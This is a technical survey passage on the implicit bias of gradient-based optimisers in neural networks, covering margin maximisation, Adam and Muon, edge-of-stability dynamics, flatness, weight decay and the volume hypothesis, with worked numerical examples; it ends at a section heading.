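Lyu and Li extended the theorem to homogeneous neural networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019). A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number z multiplies its output by z^L. L-layer ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. If gradient flow brings the exponential or logistic loss below 1, so that every training example is classified correctly, the loss goes to zero and the parameters converge in direction. The limit is a stationary point (KKT point) of the problem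 of minimising the parameters' Euclidean norm while keeping every score at or above 1.

This problem is convex for a linear classifier, so a stationary point is optimal. For a deeper network, stationarity rules out only first-order improvements. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) shows that the limit need not even be a local optimum.

One of their examples is a ReLU network with two neurons and two training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label 1. Suppose the first neuron starts active on both inputs with a positive output weight, and the second starts inactive on both. The second neuron never receives a gradient, so the first has to fit both inputs alone. After rescaling so that both scores are 1, the squared parameters of the limit sum to 8. If each neuron fits one input instead, the sum can be as low as 3.88. Using the second neuron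 even slightly would reduce the norm, but in the limit its weights are zero relative to the norm of all the parameters. Its output is a product of two weights, so small changes to them from zero have no first-order effect.

If the neurons start in random directions, this configuration has a probability of about 0.6%. Moving the two inputs closer to opposite directions makes the gap between the norms as large as one likes, but it also makes the configuration rarer. Vardi and colleagues prove stronger guarantees for several kinds of network:

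| Network | Limit of gradient flow |
|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | Global optimum |
| Two-layer linear without shared weights, if no hidden neuron's weights vanish in the limit | Global optimum |
| Two-layer ReLU without shared weights, if every neuron's input is nonzero on every example | Local optimum, possibly not global |
| Two-layer ReLU in general | Possibly not a local optimum |

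Where the limit is the global optimum, the representation cost determines which function the network learns. For a two-layer diagonal network, this cost is the ℓ1 norm. The size of the initialisation does not affect the limit in classification, but which weights start at exactly zero does. If the second coordinate's weights start at zero, they remain zero, and the network trained on (1, 2) can use only the first coordinate, although the second would achieve the same margin with a smaller ℓ1 norm.

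The nuclear norm fails as a general rule for matrix completion, but Soudry and colleagues report that it helps determine the solution for matrix factorisation with the exponential loss. Under extra assumptions about convergence, they report, the product of the factors tends to the direction with the largest margin relative to its nuclear norm, whatever the initialisation.

### The norm changes with the optimiser

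Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of Euclidean length. Steepest descent generalises this by measuring the length of a step in some other norm. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) relates the solution to this choice: for linear classifiers, steepest descent in a given norm maximises the margin in the same norm. The single example with input (1, 2) shows the effect:

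| Method | Direction of each step | Norm | Smallest w with a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | ℓ2 | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Sign descent, which moves every weight equally far | (1, 1) | ℓ∞, the largest absolute weight | (0.33, 0.33) |
| Coordinate descent, which moves only the weight with the steepest slope | (0, 1) | ℓ1 | (0, 0.5) |

For the new input (3, −2), sign descent predicts the label 1 and the other two methods predict −1.

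Two optimisers commonly used to train large language models resemble steepest descent in norms other than ℓ2. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. When gradients change slowly, this ratio is close to 1 or −1, as in sign descent. Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix and, in its idealised form, sets all the nonzero singular values of the averaged gradient to 1. This is steepest descent, with momentum, in the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) proves that idealised Muon maximises the spectral margin for linear classifiers.

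Gronich and Vardi (2026) extend these results to deeper networks in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. They prove that Adam's limit direction is a stationary point of the margin problem for the ℓ∞ norm, and that Muon's is a stationary point of the margin problem for the largest spectral norm among the layers. They assume infinitely small steps, a network that is smooth in its parameters, and convergence in direction to a classifier with a positive margin. The learning rate must also fall faster than t^(1/L − 1), but slowly enough that its sum diverges. The smoothness assumption excludes ordinary ReLU networks unless a further condition holds, and their ReLU experiments appeared to violate that condition.

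Their experiments nevertheless gave the predicted ranking for both kinds of network. They trained two-layer networks to separate even from odd digits in 2,048 MNIST images, stopping at a loss of 10⁻⁸. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest ℓ2 margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest ℓ∞ margins. These finite runs are useful evidence because the theorems concern only a limit.

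Engineers often use Muon for weight matrices and Adam for the other parameters. For this combination, the norm in the theorem is the larger of two quantities: the spectral norm of the matrices multiplied by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's, and the ℓ∞ norm of the other parameters. Changing one of the learning rates therefore changes the norm.

### Adam with a constant learning rate

The condition on the learning rate turns out to be essential for Adam. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, consider learning rates proportional to t^α, where α = 0 means a constant rate. For a network with three layers, their results and the earlier ones give three cases:

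| Exponent α | What Adam's limit is stationary for |
|---|---|
| Below −0.67 | The ℓ∞ margin, for smooth networks |
| From −0.67 to −0.17 | The ℓ∞ margin, if the gradient settles in a direction with no zero entries |
| Above −0.17 | An ℓ2 margin with a different weight on each parameter |

For a network with L layers, the boundaries are 1/L − 1 and 1/L − ½, so a constant rate falls in the last case when L is at least 3.

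The difference comes from Adam's running average of squared gradients, which at a common setting keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step. With a constant learning rate, full-size steps would make a deep network's loss fall so quickly that this average could not shrink as fast as the squared gradients. The average then stays large compared with the current squared gradients, which shortens the steps, so the loss falls by a factor of e about every 2,000 steps, almost regardless of the learning rate. Squared gradients now shrink at least as fast as the weight on old ones, so the early gradients never become negligible in the average. The ratios between different parameters' averages stop changing, and Adam turns into gradient descent with a fixed learning rate for each parameter, set largely by what happened early in training.

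Gronich and Vardi prove that in this case, for deep linear networks with one neuron per layer, no fixed function except a constant can replace the norm. On the same two training examples, different starting weights lead to a continuous range of limiting directions. For wider linear networks, they rule out every non-constant convex function, including all squared norms, but a suitable non-convex function could still exist.

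The experiments used three-layer ReLU networks and 1,024 MNIST images. As predicted, the ℓ∞ margin was largest for the fastest-decaying learning rate and smallest for nearly constant ones. With a constant rate, a chosen run also had a larger margin than four other runs when measured with the weights from the chosen run's endpoint. That comparison is weaker evidence because it involves only five runs and the weights were computed after training.

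The theorems leave out the small constant that software adds to Adam's denominator to avoid division by zero. Once the gradients are small enough, this constant dominates the denominator, and the solution should in theory drift towards the one that maximises the ordinary ℓ2 margin. With the usual value of 10⁻⁸, the ℓ2 margin rose late in training for the faster-decaying schedules, but the ranking of the schedules by ℓ∞ margin stayed the same to the end.

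### Muon as software implements it

A similar constant changes the limit for Muon. Computing exact singular values is slow, so Muon divides the gradient by its norm plus a small constant ε, then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that for linear classifiers this version maximises the Frobenius margin, as gradient descent does. When the gradient is much smaller than ε, dividing by its norm plus ε is nearly the same as dividing by ε, and the polynomial is nearly linear for such small inputs, so the update is nearly proportional to the gradient. The remaining differences add up to a finite distance, which becomes negligible as the weights grow.

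For a single example whose input is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the ratio of the solution's diagonal entries is 2 for the Frobenius solution and 1 for the spectral solution. Setting ε to zero does not restore the spectral solution. With the standard polynomial and five iterations, the ratio is between 0.56 and 0.75, so training maximises neither the Frobenius margin nor the spectral margin. Wu and colleagues recover the spectral margin by using a different polynomial and increasing the number of iterations during training, reaching 69 at the millionth step.

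These results describe a very late stage of training. At the default ε of 10⁻⁷, five iterations multiply a tiny singular value by about 485, so the update becomes linear only when the gradient's norm is well below 2·10⁻¹⁰. For the logistic loss and inputs of norm 1, the theorem also requires a step size below about 10⁻⁹. Idealised Muon may therefore model ordinary training better, even though it has the wrong limit.

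### Mini-batches

Most of these theorems assume that every step uses all the training data. Plain stochastic gradient descent with small steps still reaches the maximum ℓ2 margin in the limit, because the mini-batch gradients average to the full gradient. The assumption matters a great deal for sign descent, because the average of the mini-batch gradients' signs generally differs from the sign of their average.

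*The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) gives a case in which sign descent never classifies both of two separable examples correctly. The inputs are (1, −0.5) in class 1 and (0.5, −1) in class 2. Let d be the class 1 weights minus the class 2 weights, so the model chooses class 1 when d·x is positive. Both examples are classified correctly when d = (1, 1). But if sign descent starts at zero and processes one example at a time, each step on the first example adds a multiple of (1, −1) to d, and each step on the second subtracts one. d is therefore always a multiple of (1, −1), so d·x is the same for both inputs and at least one example is always misclassified.

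Momentum helps by averaging gradients over many mini-batches before the optimiser takes their sign or normalises them. The theorem guarantees a margin that falls short of the maximum by a gap, which shrinks as the batches get larger or the momentum parameter approaches 1. This guarantee is conservative. With ten batches per epoch, it requires a momentum parameter above 0.998, but in an experiment with ten batches, normalised gradient descent converged to the maximum-margin solution at 0.99. At 0.5 it came closer to that solution than without momentum but did not reach it. Variance reduction, which corrects each mini-batch gradient using a full gradient computed once per epoch, provably restores the full-batch limit for every batch size, though with a slower guaranteed rate.

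Without either remedy, training on one example at a time can have a different bias. Li, Tang and Zou prove this for data in which each input lies along an axis belonging to its class. The limit depends on the number of examples in each class but not on the lengths of their inputs. By contrast, adding copies of an example does not change a maximum-margin solution, but shortening a support vector's input can.

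### Several solutions with the same margin

Even an exact result about the margin may leave the solution undetermined. Suppose the only training input is a matrix with 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. A diagonal weight matrix with entries 1 and c gives this input a score of 1 and has a spectral norm of 1 for every c between −1 and 1. All these matrices maximise the spectral margin, but they make different predictions for an input whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the bottom right corner.

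Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) show in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* that this freedom can affect generalisation. They study idealised Muon without momentum on matrix inputs that combine a signal shared by the whole class with a "shortcut", a rank-1 pattern unique to each example. Some training labels are wrong, and a classifier can fit them only by memorising shortcuts. To find the direction that training selects, they track each example's share of the total loss. Under suitable conditions, these shares converge to the unique solution of a companion optimisation problem. That solution determines the direction, even though the margin problem does not.

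One simulation used 100 examples, each with a 45% chance of being mislabelled. When all the shortcuts shared a singular direction, spectral descent classified new inputs almost perfectly and gradient descent did little better than chance. When the shortcuts pointed in many directions, gradient descent did substantially better. Both methods fitted all the training labels after one step, so the difference came from which interpolating solution they reached. Braun and colleagues also prove that, in some regimes, spectral descent generalises better after a single step than in the limit. A larger spectral margin therefore does not guarantee better predictions. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) similarly notes that implicit-bias results do not by themselves show that one optimiser generalises better than another.

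### Whether each optimiser has its own norm

For full-batch steepest descent on linear classifiers, each optimiser has its own norm, determined by its update rule, and the starting point does not affect the maximum margin. This is consistent with the norm account if each norm is known before training.

Alternatively, the norm could summarise how the optimiser behaves late in training, and so change whenever that behaviour changes. Muon fits this reading better, because its norm depends on ε, the polynomial and the number of iterations. A defender of the norm account could reply that an engineer chooses all of these before training, so each complete training recipe might still have its own norm.

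This reply fails for Adam with a constant learning rate on deep linear networks. Two runs with the same recipe and data can have different limiting directions, and the weighted norm that describes each run depends on that run's gradients. The norm describes the result correctly but can't be known before training. Gradient descent on ReLU networks has a milder form of this problem. Its norm is known in advance, but the margin problem can have several stationary points, and which one training reaches depends on which neurons are active at the start.

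## Flatness, step size, gradient noise and weight decay

Almost all the theorems so far describe gradient flow, or gradient descent with steps small enough to approximate it. Ordinary training takes steps of finite size, often follows noisy gradients, and usually includes weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights. Each of these can change which interpolating solution a model reaches.

### Why large steps cannot settle in a sharp minimum

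The one-parameter loss ½Sx² has curvature (second derivative) S and gradient Sx, so a gradient descent step with learning rate η replaces x with (1 − ηS)x. The iterates approach the minimum at 0 only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, which for positive S means that S is below 2/η. With η = 0.1, S must be below 20. Each step multiplies x by −0.9 at S = 19, so x changes sign and shrinks, and by −1.1 at S = 21, so x changes sign and grows. Gradient flow converges for both values of S.

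With many parameters, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the loss's matrix of second derivatives, whose largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Gradient descent can therefore converge to an interpolating solution only if the sharpness there is at most 2/η, except from exceptional starting points.

This limit changes the outcome of Razin and Cohen's two-by-two problem, where gradient flow can send the unseen entry w to infinity. With two factors, w is the product of a row of W2 and a column of W1, so the longer of the two has a squared length of at least |w|. The longer one also helps produce one of the two observed 1s, so the sharpness at a perfect fit is at least its squared length. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 therefore cannot settle at a solution where |w| is above 2,000.

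Finite steps also break the conservation laws behind many of the earlier proofs. Suppose a model outputs uv, with loss ½(uv − 1)². Gradient flow keeps the imbalance u² − v² constant, but a gradient descent step of size η multiplies it by 1 − η²r², where r = uv − 1 is the current error. The sharpness at any solution is u² + v². Gradient flow started at (u, v) = (4, 0.26) stops almost at once near (4, 0.25), where the sharpness is about 16. Gradient descent with η = 0.2 cannot settle there, because the sharpness exceeds the stability limit of 2/η = 10. The loss climbs from 0.0008 to 16.7 in seven steps, the imbalance shrinks sharply, and training ends near (0.73, 1.38) with a sharpness of 2.4.

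Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) study this balancing effect in *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases*, for a family of functions with the same minima. They prove that the effect depends on how the loss behaves away from the minima. If the loss changes too steeply there, large steps rebalance the weights from fewer starting points. In their neural network experiments, the choice of loss and activation function made a similar difference.

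### The edge of stability

In neural networks, the limit affects most of training. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run, in which a vision transformer was trained on part of CIFAR10 using full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, so the limit was 200. The sharpness rose during early training, a pattern known as progressive sharpening, and reached 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then oscillated more and more widely along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, and the loss began to rise. But training did not diverge. The sharpness fell below 200, the oscillations shrank, and the cycle began again.

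For the rest of the run the sharpness hovered near 200 while the loss fell unevenly. This regime is the edge of stability. Progressive sharpening has no accepted explanation, but the drop in sharpness does. Suppose the weights are at distance x from their average position w, along the top eigenvector u. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xS·u + ½x²·∇S(w),

where S is now the sharpness at w. The middle term drives the oscillation and averages to zero, because x keeps changing sign. The last term does not average to zero, because x² is never negative. Each step therefore also moves slightly downhill on the sharpness, and the effect strengthens as the oscillations grow.

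Cohen and colleagues use this expansion to derive an equation for the averaged path, which they call a central flow. When one eigenvalue has reached the limit, the equation is

dw/dt = −η·[∇L(w) + ½σ²·∇S(w)], with σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖².

Here σ² is the average of x², and the formula gives the only value of σ² that holds the sharpness at 2/η. Substituting this value removes the part of ∇L that would raise the sharpness. The averaged path therefore follows gradient flow until it reaches the boundary of the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and then moves along that boundary. A larger learning rate speeds up training but makes the region smaller.

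The central flow closely predicted the weights, the variance of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve for several architectures. An older correction to gradient flow, which penalises the squared length of the gradient, failed at the edge of stability. The derivation of the central flow is informal and covers only full-batch training. The flow becomes less accurate at very large learning rates and after large spikes in the loss. Errors are more common with cross-entropy loss than with squared error. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) continues the work on such models.

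Central flows support the dynamical account because they use one equation to predict the training path for many networks and data sets. Finding the endpoint still requires solving that equation from the starting point.

### When flatness and small norm conflict

In the uv example, the sharpness of a solution equals its squared norm, so large steps reduce both. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues, 2026) found that sharpness and norm usually move in opposite directions in neural networks.

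Their basic model was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained by full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR10. For each configuration they fixed the initial weights, varied the learning rate, and stopped every run at the same training loss. They also approximated gradient flow numerically and recorded its maximum sharpness, s_GF. Further experiments covered the full data sets, wider and deeper networks, tanh units, convolutional networks, a ResNet, vision transformers and cross-entropy loss.

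The results changed abruptly at a learning rate of about 2/s_GF. Below it, the norm and sharpness of the trained network were nearly constant and close to those of the gradient flow solution. Above it, the sharpness fell, following 2/η closely when the loss was squared error, and the ℓ1, ℓ2 and nuclear norms of the weights generally rose. But widening the network on MNIST without deepening it made the norm fall and then level off, and with initial weights ten times larger the norm fell as the learning rate rose.

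Even below the critical rate, gradient descent and gradient flow could end far apart with almost the same norm and sharpness, so these two numbers are not enough to identify the solution.

In the experiments by Matveev and colleagues, the networks with the smallest norms never had the lowest test error. In about half of the 48 configurations they list, test error was U-shaped, with its minimum at an intermediate learning rate, though they mark some of these cases as inconclusive. When one end of the learning-rate range was clearly best, it was always the high end. Some configurations differ only in when training stopped, so they overlap, and most use a single random seed. The experiments are good evidence that a small norm alone does not explain generalisation in these networks, but weaker evidence that an intermediate learning rate is best in general.

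Matveev and colleagues also analyse a model small enough to solve by hand. It predicts a1·x1 + a2·x2, where each coefficient aᵢ is the square of a trained weight. It is trained on one example, whose inputs x1 and x2 are positive. The squared norm of the weights is a1 + a2, and the sharpness at a perfect fit is 4(x1²·a1 + x2²·a2). Producing one unit of output through input i therefore adds 1/xᵢ to the squared norm and 4xᵢ to the sharpness. The solution of smallest norm uses only the larger input, and the flattest solution uses only the smaller.

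Their numerical example has inputs (0.5, 3) and label 1. To measure generalisation, they assume the true rule is x1 + x2 plus noise of variance 1, and that new inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The loss is half the squared error, so the expected loss on new data is at least 0.5. The table gives four solutions that fit the training example exactly.

| Solution | (a1, a2) | Squared norm | Sharpness | Largest usable η | Expected loss |
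|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm | (0, 0.33) | 0.33 | 12 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| On the boundary for η = 0.2 | (0.40, 0.27) | 0.67 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Best generalisation | (0.86, 0.19) | 1.05 | 7.7 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Flattest | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Gradient flow from a small start ends near the solution in the first row. As the learning rate rises above 0.17, gradient descent has to end at flatter solutions, and with a well-chosen rate it came close to the best one. It diverged at rates well below those needed to reach the flattest solution. The general theorem proves only that the two minimisers differ. The finding that neither generalises best depends on the example and on the assumed true rule.

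With many Gaussian training examples, the sharpness is roughly proportional to the largest coefficient, so large steps favour solutions that spread the output over many coefficients. Gradient flow from a small initialisation favours sparse solutions instead.

### Whether flatness predicts generalisation

The usual argument for flatness is that a small change in the weights barely affects the loss at a flat minimum, so the difference between training data and new data should also have little effect. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which explicitly penalises sharpness, has improved test accuracy on standard image benchmarks.

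A well-known objection by Dinh and colleagues is that a network that generalises well can be arbitrarily sharp. They use the rescaling of a ReLU neuron from the first section, which changes the weights but not the function. For a single example with input 1, that rescaling raises the sharpness at a perfect fit from 2 to 100.01. Some newer measures of sharpness are unaffected by rescaling, but Matveev and colleagues cite experiments in which these also had no notable correlation with test performance, and in some cases sharper minima did better.

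Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, point out that the flattest solution may still generalise well even if the objection is correct. They prove this for matrix factorisation, measuring flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. If the measurements have the restricted isometry property for rank 1 with constant δ, the nuclear norm of the flattest interpolating solution is at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times the minimum, whatever the depth. For δ = 0.1, that is at most about 22% above the minimum.

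The reason is easiest to see with two square factors. At a perfect fit, the trace is approximately proportional to the sum of the squared factor norms, and the minimum of that sum for a given product is twice the product's nuclear norm. The theorem does not establish whether training reaches the flattest solution.

It also leaves open which property explains the good predictions. Matveev and colleagues suggest that flat solutions may generalise in matrix problems simply because they are close to solutions with a small nuclear norm. But they also describe a classification example with only two training points in which, in high dimensions, the flattest classifier misclassifies about half of new points from one class, while the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies nearly all of them.

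The experimental evidence is hard to summarise. Gatmiry and colleagues cite a large comparison by Jiang and colleagues as showing that sharpness measures correlate best with generalisation, while Matveev and colleagues cite the same comparison among studies that found little correlation. Flatness seems to be a useful predictor of generalisation for some models and some definitions of sharpness, but not a general explanation of it.

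### How label noise selects a flat solution

Mini-batch noise usually fades as a model approaches an interpolating solution, because each example's gradient goes to zero. In label-noise training, gradient noise persists because the algorithm adds a fresh random error of +σ or −σ to an example's label each time it uses the example. The weights therefore keep moving after the model has fitted the true labels.

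Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, show that this method behaves as if it were minimising L + λR, where λ = ησ²/B, B is the batch size, and

R = −(1/2η)·Σ ln(1 − ηsᵢ/2).

The sum runs over the eigenvalues sᵢ of the Hessian. For small steps, R is close to a quarter of the trace. With larger steps, R penalises large eigenvalues more heavily. An eigenvalue of 1/η, which is half the stability limit, contributes 39% more to R than to a quarter of the trace.

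The mechanism resembles the one at the edge of stability. Label noise makes the weights fluctuate around a solution, and along a direction with curvature s, their mean squared displacement settles at λ/(2 − ηs), or about λ/2 when the step size η is small. The quadratic term in the expansion of the gradient then reduces the curvature in every such direction, not only along the top eigenvector.

In the problem x1 + 2·x2 = 5, if each xᵢ is a difference of two squares, the smallest possible trace for a given solution is 4|x1| + 16|x2|. This is 40 for (0, 2.5), 36 for (1, 2) and 20 for (5, 0). Label noise therefore moves the model towards (5, 0), whereas gradient flow from a small start ends near (0, 2.5). Both solutions are sparse, but they use different features. If all features had the same scale, the trace would be proportional to the ℓ1 norm.

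R fits neither account neatly. It depends on the training inputs, so it is not a norm fixed in advance. But anyone who knows the inputs can write it down without following the training path, and the initial weights matter less than in gradient flow.

*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) describes an initial phase in which training fits the data and a later one in which it lowers the regulariser R among the solutions with zero error. The later phase is slow. With η = 0.01, σ = 1 and B = 10, λ is 0.001, so each step moves the weights by only about 0.00001 times the gradient of R.

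Damian and colleagues prove that training comes close to a stationary point of the regularised loss, not necessarily to the flattest solution. Their theorem requires a smooth model, a step size clearly below the stability limit, and label noise. Without label noise, stochastic gradient descent that starts at a poor interpolating solution stays there. In diagonal networks, as an earlier section described, ordinary mini-batch steps mainly shift the effective starting point.

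### Weight decay and factorised matrices

Weight decay adds (γ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where θ contains all the weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. For a product of two weight matrices, the identity for factor norms implies that the smallest penalty over all factors with the same product is γ times the nuclear norm of that product.

The minimum of the new objective then approaches a solution of smallest nuclear norm as γ shrinks to zero. An interpolating solution with the smallest possible nuclear norm, ν, has zero loss and therefore an objective value of γν. The objective value at the minimum is no higher, so the loss there is at most γν, which vanishes with γ, and the nuclear norm is at most ν. The norm account therefore holds by construction for the minimum of this objective.

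In Li, Luo and Lyu's four-by-four problem with R = 100, gradient flow reaches the rank-1 completion, but weak weight decay on two factors favours the rank-2 completion because its nuclear norm is far smaller. With N factors the penalty becomes (γN/2)·Σ σₖ^(2/N), which gets closer to being proportional to the rank as N grows, but the rank-1 completion has the lower penalty only if there are at least 14 factors.

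Training may not reach the global minimum of the objective. With three or more factors, all-zero weights are a local minimum for every positive γ, because for weights of size ε the penalty is of order ε² and the product is at most of order ε³.

Theorems that take the initial weights to zero fail for products of three or more factors if the weight decay coefficient γ stays fixed. Suppose N equal factors of size a represent a singular value whose growth lowers the loss at rate g. Gradient flow with weight decay gives da/dt = g·a^(N−1) − γa. At depth 3, a grows only if it starts above γ/g, which is 0.0025 when γ = 0.01 and g = 4. At depth 2, a grows from any positive starting value as long as g exceeds γ.

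### The slow late phase

Weight decay also shrinks quantities that gradient flow conserves. In the difference-of-squares model xᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², gradient flow keeps each product uᵢ·vᵢ at its starting value, α. Weight decay at rate γ shrinks the product to α·e^(−2γt) by time t. The equations for x are otherwise unchanged, so once the model fits the data, it stays close to the solution that gradient flow would have reached if the products had started at this smaller value.

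For x1 + 2·x2 = 5 with an initial α of 10 and γ = 0.001, the model fits the data within 0.05 units of time. It then moves slowly from one solution to another:

| Time | Current α | Approximate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | (0.999, 2.000) |
| 1,151 | 1 | (0.925, 2.038) |
| 2,303 | 0.1 | (0.456, 2.272) |
| 3,454 | 0.01 | (0.155, 2.422) |
| 8,059 | 10⁻⁶ | (0.002, 2.499) |

If the true rule is (0, 2.5), the prediction for the input (1, 0) should be 0, but it starts near 1 and becomes accurate only thousands of time units after the training error has almost vanished. Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a late phase like this can produce grokking, in which a model begins to generalise long after fitting its training data. But if the true rule is (1, 2), the same late phase replaces a correct solution with a wrong one.

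Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (*Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, 2025) study how explicit penalties change mirror flow in a broad class of models, including matrix sensing and single-layer attention. They distinguish effects on the position of the bias, its type, and the range of values the model can reach. The shift in the table from a small Euclidean norm to a small ℓ1 norm is a change in the type of bias.

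These effects can outlast the penalty. Switching off weight decay at time 3,454 leaves α at 0.01, and gradient flow then removes the small remaining error without returning to (1, 2). Jacobs and colleagues report experiments in which switching off weight decay during training improved generalisation.

### Weight decay at the edge of stability

Adding (γ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian by γ, so the limit on the sharpness of the original loss should fall slightly, from 2/η to 2/η − γ. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, found much larger effects. In fully connected and convolutional networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR10 images, weight decay slowed progressive sharpening and delayed the edge of stability. It also damped the oscillations in the convolutional networks.

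In the fully connected networks, the sharpness settled well below the expected limit once γ passed a critical value. With η = γ = 0.02, it settled near 80 instead of 99.98. Saether and colleagues argue that weight decay can itself lower the sharpness by shrinking all the weights, and that above the critical value this effect outweighs progressive sharpening. The loss and the sharpness still oscillated, so a sharpness below 2/η does not show that a network trained with weight decay is following gradient flow.

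### Applying results without weight decay to models trained with it

Whether the earlier results apply depends largely on how long training lasts. Weight decay shrinks the conserved quantities by a factor of e in about 1/(2ηγ) steps, or 1,250 steps for η = γ = 0.02. Predictions about the order in which a model learns its components can hold over much shorter periods, provided the components grow faster than weight decay shrinks them. Predictions about the endpoint of indefinitely long training are less reliable, as the four-by-four problem illustrates. The training path can still matter with weight decay, because it determines which local minimum of the new objective the model reaches.

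The margin results for linear classifiers carry over more easily to training with an ℓ2 penalty. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the weights that minimise the penalised logistic loss grow large. By the earlier argument about support vectors, their direction then approaches the maximum-margin direction, which gradient descent also converges to without a penalty.

Many large models are trained with AdamW, which shrinks the weights separately from Adam's rescaled gradient step. This differs from adding an ℓ2 penalty to the loss, so the nuclear-norm argument does not apply directly to those models.

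## Volume: whether gradient descent is needed to find solutions that generalise

According to the volume hypothesis, solutions that generalise fill most of the region of parameter space that fits the data, so almost any search finds one. The hypothesis therefore explains good predictions without the training procedure, which the norm and dynamical accounts both use to explain why a model reaches one solution rather than another.

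The most direct test is an algorithm called guess and check, which redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. It uses no gradients, and each draw is independent of the last. If the draws are uniform, the chance of ending in a particular region of solutions is proportional to the region's volume. If the resulting networks predict unseen data as well as networks trained by gradient descent do, gradient descent isn't needed to explain why overparameterised models generalise.

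The idea came from comparisons between optimisers. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained an image classifier with 11 gradient methods and two non-gradient ones. All 13 methods produced classifiers that generalised far better than a linear model, which suggested that the shape of the loss mattered more than the choice of optimiser.

### Why random weights can favour simple functions

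Uniformly random weights do not give uniformly random functions, because some functions correspond to many more weight settings than others. Suppose a model predicts a1·x1 + a2·x2 + a3·x3, where each coefficient is the product of two weights and each weight is −1, 0 or 1. There are 729 weight settings. Of the nine possible pairs of weights, five have the product 0, two have the product 1 and two have the product −1. Let the only training example have input (1, 1, 1) and label 1. Six functions fit it:

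| Coefficients | Number of functions | Weight settings for each function |
|---|---|---|
| One 1 and two 0s | 3 | 2·5·5 = 50 |
| Two 1s and one −1 | 3 | 2·2·2 = 8 |

Guess and check therefore returns a function that uses a single feature in 150 of 174 cases, or 86%. The figure would be 50% with one weight per coefficient and 96% with three. The single-feature functions have more weight settings because when one weight in a pair is 0, the other can take any value.

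This preference helps only if the true rule is simple. If the true rule is (1, 1, −1), guess and check finds it in only 8 of 174 cases. For a similar reason, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that volume is not a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on data outside the training set, whereas the model alone determines which functions random weights favour. They attribute the large volume of good solutions to this preference for simple functions.

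### Guess and check on a few images

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested guess and check on real images and found test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The main experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10 images after seeing 2 to 32 examples. Bad solutions exist in this setting, since the network can fit all the training examples and still misclassify 10,000 test images.

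The training sets were small because guess and check is slow. Randomly guessing 32 binary labels gets them all right about once in 4.3 billion attempts. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free methods, such as changing one weight at a time, and again found similar accuracy. They acknowledged that these runs do not directly support the volume hypothesis. A search that improves its current best solution step by step follows a path, and need not sample solutions in proportion to their volume.

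Chiang and colleagues compared networks found by SGD with those found by guess and check only when their training losses were similar, after rescaling the weights of each layer to a standard size. They said SGD would do much better without this grouping, because most networks found by guess and check have a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the close match to the initial weights. They collected 2,000 LeNet models from each method, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 82.8% for guess and check and 83.6% for SGD. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%. Large initial weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient nearly vanish once the network classifies every training example correctly. SGD then almost stops while some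 examples are still close to the decision boundary. Smaller weights do not help guess and check, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change which class the network predicts.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. Training improved almost all of them, although they already fitted the data perfectly. The solutions that SGD tends to reach must therefore make up only a small part of the solution space in this experiment. Still, guess and check beat the chance accuracy of roughly 50% by about 33 percentage points, compared with 46 for well-initialised SGD, so much of the generalisation did not require gradient descent.

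### A theorem for data with a narrow teacher

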